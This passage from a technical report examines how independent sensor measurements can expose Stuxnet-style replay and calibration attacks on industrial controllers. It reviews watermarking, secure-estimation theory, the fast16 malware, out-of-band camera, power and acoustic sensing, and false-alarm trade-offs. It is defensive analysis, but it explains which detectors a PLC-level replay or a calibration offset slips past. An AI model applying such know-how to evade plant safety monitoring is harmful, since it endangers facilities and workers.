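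Weerakkody and colleagues propose a stronger defence, which they call a moving target. The defender connects an extra system to the plant, with its own sensors, whose behaviour changes according to a secret random sequence. Even an attacker who can read and change every command and measurement can't work out what the extra sensors should show without the secret. In a simulation with four extra state variables and two extra measurements, an attacker who knew the sequence stayed hidden, while one who knew only its statistics was easy to detect. The operator has to build and maintain the extra system, and again has to keep the secret out of the PLC.

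A simpler arrangement generates the watermark in a separate device between the PLC and the valve, and gives the random numbers only to the detector. The detector could then catch a replayed recording even if the PLC were infected. But the PLC would still receive live readings, which contain the response to the watermark, and could alter them instead of replacing them with old ones. Weerakkody and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks fail against some attackers who know the plant well enough to do this.

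An attacker who alters a sensor's calibration can achieve the same effect without knowing the watermark. Suppose the vessel's sensor reads 4 bar too low. The reading still follows every random movement of the valve, so after a brief disturbance it passes the watermark test. The controller raises the true pressure to 9 bar to keep the reading at 5 bar.

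## How independent must a second measurement be?

A second measurement is useful only if whoever falsifies the first cannot also falsify the second. An ordinary pressure gauge with its own cable to the detector would have been enough against Stuxnet's replay. If Langner is right that the attackers also altered the calibration of the existing gauges, the new gauge would have needed both its own cable and settings they could not change.

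Engineers may call a second measurement independent because it comes from another sensor, travels along another data path, relies on another physical effect, or has another maintainer or supplier. Each kind of independence protects a centrifuge cascade against a different threat.

| Second measurement | What is different | A compromise it survives | A compromise it does not survive |
|---|---|---|---|
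| Pressure gauge on the same PLC | the sensor | altered calibration of the first gauge | replay in the PLC |
| Pressure gauge with its own cable to the detector | the data path | replay in the PLC | altered calibration of both gauges |
| Vibration sensor on the same PLC | the physical effect | altered calibration of every pressure gauge | replay in the PLC |
| Motor power meter from another company, which also services it | the maintainer and supplier | an infected laptop that the first company uses to calibrate its gauges | a flaw in software that both companies use |

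A second measurement helps against a replay in the PLC only if its signal bypasses that PLC. Vibration sensors respond to a different physical effect than pressure gauges do, but at Natanz the vibration signals probably passed through the PLC that ran the replay.

A physically diverse measurement also has to respond to the hazard early enough. A microphone that detects changes in rotor speed would have been completely independent of the PLC but useless against the overpressure attack, which left the speed unchanged. Vibration may increase only when a rotor is already close to failure. Denser gas should put more drag on the rotors and raise the power their motors draw, but operators would have to measure the increase before they could rely on it.

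### How many false sensors can a plant tolerate?

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, calculate how many false sensors a plant can have before nobody can recover its true state. They describe the process and its readings as

x(t+1) = A x(t) and y(t) = C x(t) + a(t).

As before, x(t) is the true state, A describes how it changes and C describes how it appears in the readings. The new term a(t) is what the attacker adds to the readings. It is zero for sensors that aren't attacked and can take any value for the others. At most q sensors are attacked, and they are the same ones throughout the attack. The model leaves out noise, and it leaves out commands because known commands don't affect the result.

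Let z be the difference between two possible states, such as normal and dangerous pressure. A sensor responds to z if its entry in C Aᵗ z is nonzero at some time step t. The receiver can recover the state despite any q false sensors exactly when, for every nonzero z,

number of sensors that respond to z > 2q.

In other words, the plant must remain observable after the loss of any 2q sensors, meaning that the remaining readings still determine the state.

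To see why, suppose only 2q sensors respond to the difference between normal and dangerous pressure, in two groups of q. In one situation the pressure is dangerous, and the attacker makes the first group read normal. In the other the pressure is normal, and the attacker makes the second group read dangerous. The receiver gets the same readings both times, so no calculation can distinguish the two situations. Conversely, if two states can explain the same readings with at most q false sensors each, then at most 2q sensors respond to the difference between them.

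Detecting an attack requires fewer uncompromised sensors than recovering the true state. An attack stays hidden only if the attacker falsifies every sensor that responds to the difference between the true state and the reported one. So if the attacker can falsify at most q sensors, more than q responding sensors are enough to detect the attack. If one of two gauges is false, the operators can tell that something is wrong but not which gauge to believe.

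#### Three gauges and five gauges

Suppose the true pressure is five times normal and every false gauge shows the normal value of 1.

| Gauges | What the intruder controls | Readings | Majority | Do the gauges disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on separate paths | one gauge | 1, 5, 5 | 5, correct | yes |
| 3 on one PLC | the PLC | 1, 1, 1 | 1, wrong | no |
| 5 on separate paths | two gauges | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 5, correct | yes |
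| 5, three of them on one PLC | the PLC | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | 1, wrong | yes |
| 5 on one PLC | the PLC | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, wrong | no |

Three gauges tolerate one false reading and five tolerate two, but only if the attacker has to falsify each gauge separately. The theorem limits the number of false sensors, not the work needed to falsify each one. Fawzi and colleagues count an attacked communication link as an attacked sensor, so an intruder in a PLC that carries all five gauges' readings counts as having falsified all five.

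The proof still holds if engineers count intrusions instead of sensors and treat everything that one intrusion can falsify as a group. The plant must remain observable without any one group for engineers to detect a single intrusion, and without any two groups for them to recover the true state. In the fourth row of the table, the two separate gauges reveal the attack, but a system that follows the majority would ignore them. A plant with this arrangement should raise an alarm when the readings disagree instead of following the majority.

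Fawzi and colleagues also prove that for almost all linear systems, the largest tolerable number of false sensors is ⌈p/2 − 1⌉, where p is the total number of sensors and the brackets mean rounding up. This number is one for both three and four sensors. "Almost all" is meant in the mathematical sense, and real plants are often exceptions because many of their sensors don't respond to each other's part of the process.

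In a simple example, gas flows only from one vessel into a second, with one gauge on the first vessel and two on the second. A pressure change that starts in the second vessel never reaches the first gauge, so only two gauges respond, and the plant can't tolerate a false reading. If engineers move the first gauge to the second vessel, all three gauges eventually respond to a change in either vessel, and the plant can tolerate one false reading. In practice, the response to a change in the first vessel might be too weak to stand out from the noise.

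Checking this condition for a whole plant is hard because the simple method may require examining every subset of sensors, and WADI's 82 sensors have about 5 × 10²⁴ subsets. An engineer can check it by hand for one hazard and a few gauges.

Recovering the state is also hard in general, because the ideal method is to find the smallest set of false sensors that could explain the readings. Fawzi and colleagues replace it with a faster method that minimizes the total size of the discrepancies. For gauges that measure the same pressure at one moment, this gives the median. With mixed sensors, it works only if no q sensors together respond to any change as strongly as all the others combined. Otherwise, one very sensitive instrument could outweigh several uncompromised ones.

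The same paper describes a plant in which a local controller receives true readings over protected wires, while the links to the supervisory system are open to attack. Engineers can adjust how the local controller acts so that the supervisory system tolerates more false readings. Stuxnet created the opposite situation by infecting the local controller.

### Data paths that only look separate

Two readings can arrive from different computers and still come from the same place in a PLC's memory. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports a test in which attackers disconnected the cable between a PLC and its remote input/output unit, which collects the sensor signals. The PLC kept running on the last values it had received. One detector checked whether the values in the PLC obeyed the physical rules of the process, and another read its data from the historian.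 Neither detected the attack, because the PLC had passed the same frozen values to the historian.

A new kind of check doesn't help if it gets its data from the compromised PLC. *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (2026) proposes to authenticate sensors with a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing differences that are very hard to copy. The circuit compares each sensor's voltage with a stored baseline, but it reads that voltage from the PLC's input register. Stuxnet wrote its recording into the PLC's stored inputs, so the circuit would probably have checked the recording instead of the real voltage. The design is easy to install because it requires no changes to the plant's architecture, but this also leaves it dependent on the PLC.

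*Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) tested SCADMAN, which estimates how the controllers should behave and compares this with what they do, against recordings played back to the operators' screens, as in popular accounts of Stuxnet. SCADMAN missed none of the replays and had a false-alarm rate of 0.36%. A refinement that allows for small timing errors removed the false alarms at the normal threshold. This is good evidence that SCADMAN can detect a replay that affects only the screens. But SCADMAN can take its data from the historian, which gets them from the PLCs. If the PLC itself sent recorded readings, the historian would store them and SCADMAN would receive them too.

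A defender can also read values directly from network traffic, as in *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026). Two of its four attack scenarios are "split-view" attacks, in which the supervisory records look normal while the control-level records still contain the abnormal values. Comparing the two levels could expose such an attack. In the other two scenarios, the false value reaches the PLC's control logic, so the two levels may agree.

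Where the defender taps the network is crucial, because during Stuxnet's replay only traffic between the sensors and the PLC could have carried the true pressure.

The experiments at Purdue's research reactor have a similar limitation. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* assumes that the detector receives the same data as the operators. Vasili and colleagues assume an intruder with access just above the level of the physical equipment. The rod-movement signals stayed genuine only because the researchers chose not to falsify them, not because a protected path carried them.

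### fast16 and the second computer

Replacing one computer with another doesn't help if the same intrusion reaches both. This is called a common compromise: one intrusion falsifies two sources that were supposed to check each other. The malware fast16, whose core parts date from 2005, appears to have been built to cause this kind of compromise.

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) was the first public analysis of malware that altered engineering simulation programs as a computer read them from disk, making them calculate wrong results. Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two target programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, and found that the malware interfered only with simulations of nuclear detonations, where it lowered the calculated pressure. These were computed values, not replayed readings, but an engineer who distrusted them would also have thought to get a second result from somewhere else.

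According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, which draws on interviews with Symantec's researchers, engineers who tried a different computer would still have got the same results. SentinelOne's and Symantec's own reports support a more cautious claim. SentinelOne writes that checking the calculation on a separate system would defeat the sabotage, but that a different answer was less likely because the malware spread through a shared network. Symantec confirms that fast16 copied itself to other machines on the local network and was built not to leave it, but its report doesn't discuss what would happen if someone repeated a calculation. These conclusions are inferred from the code, and Symantec says it remains unclear how the users reacted.

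The code also shows where a second calculation would probably have given a different result. Fast16 would not install itself on a computer if it found any of 18 security products, and the version SentinelOne analysed relied on weak or default administrator passwords to spread. An uninfected computer outside the network would have given the correct answer.

Changing the software was less reliable. The malware attacked up to ten versions of two competing programs. Symantec noticed that the malware's developers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one, perhaps because the users had gone back to the older version when their results looked wrong. If so, the attackers noticed the change and adapted. An attacker with enough time and good information could respond the same way to a plant that buys its second gauge from another supplier.

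Symantec also thinks experts might have noticed inconsistencies, because fast16 changed individual output values and left related ones unchanged. Untouched sensors can expose a partial replay in the same way.

### Tests of measurements outside the control network

The most relevant recent test, *ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025), filmed an industrial robot from above with a camera that the robot's controller could not influence. Software separated the robot from the background in each image, and a learned model converted its outline into joint angles. The detector compared these with the angles reported by the robot's own sensors, called encoders. A statistical model of the usual differences set the alarm threshold for each frame.

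The researchers trained everything on data from normal operation. They then replayed normal encoder readings while the tip of the arm strayed from its path by less than a centimetre. Their method raised the alarm earlier and more often than the three methods they compared it with, and its advantage was largest for the smallest deviations. This is direct evidence that an independent view can expose replay without training on examples of attacks. But a robot arm is easy to film and repeats the same movements, and a camera can't measure gas pressure inside a steel centrifuge.

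#### Power consumption

Power consumption can reveal altered software as well as altered machinery. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) screened electronic devices for tampered firmware (built-in software). It trained a model on 1,600 power recordings of untampered firmware, used another 400 to set the alarm threshold, and tested the model on 2,000 recordings of tampered firmware.

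| Tampering | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Several changes combined | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| A subtle change to encrypted output | 53% | 70% |

These tests did not include replay or an industrial plant. In principle, a similar meter on a PLC's power supply might detect foreign code without relying on anything the PLC reports. However, the method checks only code that runs during a measurement, and Stuxnet's attack routine stayed inactive for weeks at a time. Continuous monitoring would need a much lower false-alarm rate, because one check a minute at a 1% rate would produce about 14 false alarms a day.

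#### Sound and electrical signals

Two studies from 2019 tested sound. In one, *Implementing SCADA Scenarios and Introducing Attacks to Obtain Training Data*, researchers set a PLC to report normal values while a pump ran dry or a valve let water leak from a container. A microphone gave the most promising additional data, including a stronger peak at 300 Hz when the pump ran dry. The PLC's false values didn't come from a recording, but this doesn't affect the microphone because it doesn't use them. The temperature and flow readings came from the system's internal sensors for convenience, so they were not fully independent.

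*Discussing the Feasibility of Acoustic Sensors for Side Channel-aided Industrial Intrusion Detection* (2019) found that high-frequency sound was louder than normal during two attacks, one while the pump was running and one while it was idle. It suggests training an automatic detector on such differences. Results from a quiet laboratory are weak evidence that such a detector would work in a hall with thousands of spinning centrifuges, where a microphone would pick up many machines at once.

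Another approach is to read a sensor's electrical signal from its wire before it reaches the PLC. SIGA, which sells equipment for this, reports detecting all simulated attacks in under a second, including some that did not show up in the PLC or SCADA values. This is a seller's account of its own product, so it is much weaker evidence than a published experiment with a false-alarm rate.

An attacker might also fool the additional sensor itself. *SoK* (2025) surveys ways to fool sensors, including microphones, with physical signals such as sound or electromagnetic interference. *NoiSense* cites such attacks carried out from a few centimetres away. An intruder with only network access couldn't do this, but someone inside the plant could.

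### Disagreement without an attack

Two gauges never agree perfectly, even when neither has been tampered with. Suppose normal pressure is 1, each gauge has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the alarm sounds when the readings differ by 0.5 or more. The difference between the readings has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so random errors alone would practically never set off the alarm.

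An independent gauge that drifts by 0.02 a month may be wrong by up to 0.24 if staff recalibrate it once a year.

- **If the gauge reads high,** a random difference of only 0.26 sets off the alarm. At one reading per second, and with independent errors, that would happen about ten times a day. Averaging ten readings before each comparison would almost eliminate these false alarms.
- **If the gauge reads low,** the alarm during a replay sounds at 1.74 times normal pressure instead of 1.5. If the pressure rises steadily to five times normal in two hours, the alarm comes after 22 minutes instead of 15. The operators then have only 8 minutes before the pressure reaches the limit of twice normal.

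Automatically adjusting the independent gauge to match the PLC's reading would correct drift, but it would also gradually remove the evidence of an attack. Staff should instead calibrate the gauge against a known pressure, preferably with different tools from the ones they use for the other gauges.

Faults will cause far more disagreements between gauges than attacks will. Six cascades with 15 stages each, and two gauges per stage, would have 180 gauges. If each failed once in ten years, the plant would have 18 faults a year. After twenty alarms caused by faulty gauges, operators might assume that the next one has the same cause. A third gauge on its own path would help, because it would usually show which of the other two was wrong.

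Changes in the process also cause disagreements between measurements, especially measurements of different physical effects. *Implementing SCADA Scenarios and Introducing Attacks to Obtain Training Data* notes that such changes are difficult to distinguish from attacks. A new production schedule may change how a pump sounds, but two gauges on the same pipe should still agree.

Investigating these disagreements takes time, but it can also uncover faulty equipment. Control Global's *The unaddressed cyber frontier*, another column about an unnamed factory, describes a 2022 reliability project in which engineers read sensor signals directly from the wires. They found failed sensors, misconfigured valves and badly running pumps, and the column puts the loss of productivity at 3%. A plant might therefore justify independent measurements partly by the ordinary faults they reveal.

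### One honest reading among dozens of replayed ones

An independent gauge can fail to raise an alarm even when it works perfectly, if its reading is only one of many inputs to a learned detector. A simple model shows the problem. Suppose n readings normally rise and fall together on the same scale, and an autoencoder reproduces all of them as their average. During an attack, m independent readings differ from the replayed ones by d. The reconstruction error is then

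error = (m/n) × (1 − m/n) × d².

In this example, pressure is scaled so that 1 means ten times normal. The replayed gauges show 0.1 and an independent gauge shows 0.5, so the difference, d, is 0.4. The threshold is 0.005, as in the earlier examples.

| Readings in the model | Independent readings | Reconstruction error | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 1 | 0.0019 | no |
| 83 | 3 | 0.0056 | yes |
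| 9 | 1 | 0.0158 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0400 | yes |

A plant that added one independent gauge to a model with 82 other readings would get no alarm at five times normal pressure. The alarm would go off only when the pressure reached about 7.5 times normal.

The formula also predicts that a partial replay is easiest to detect when the attacker replays half the readings. That roughly matches the experiments by Erba and colleagues, in which recall was highest at intermediate numbers of replayed sensors.

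Using fewer readings reduces the problem. Vasili and colleagues chose nine of the more than 2,000 signals available at their reactor, partly to save computing time. Using so few also gave each genuine signal a much larger share of the error.

A separate comparison rule avoids the problem. It raises an alarm if the independent gauge and the PLC's reading of the same pressure differ by more than 0.05 on this scale, which is half the normal pressure. If the pressure reached five times normal while the PLC still reported a normal value, the difference would be eight times the threshold, regardless of how many other sensors the plant has. Operators would also know which two instruments to check.

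Engineers could instead give the independent reading more weight inside the model, but this can backfire if they apply the weight during training. The autoencoder receives the reading as an input, so it may learn to copy it accurately to the output, which makes the reconstruction error disappear. It is safer to apply the weight only when calculating the alarm, or to withhold the reading from the model and have it predict that reading from the others.

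The second option resembles the earlier reactor study that predicted one critical signal. But if that signal has a path the intruder cannot alter, the plant no longer needs to keep the choice of signal secret.

A simple rule is enough to compare two pressure gauges, but the relationship between pressure and motor power depends on the equipment, so a learned model is useful for converting one measurement into the other. *ViSTR-GP* converts camera images into joint angles, which a separate test then compares with the encoder readings. For the cascade, a model could learn how much power the motors normally draw at each pressure and speed from data that engineers have checked against an independent gauge. The comparison should run on a computer that neither the PLC nor the SCADA server can change. It should also have its own alarm, because averaging its result with dozens of normal-looking readings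 could hide a disagreement.
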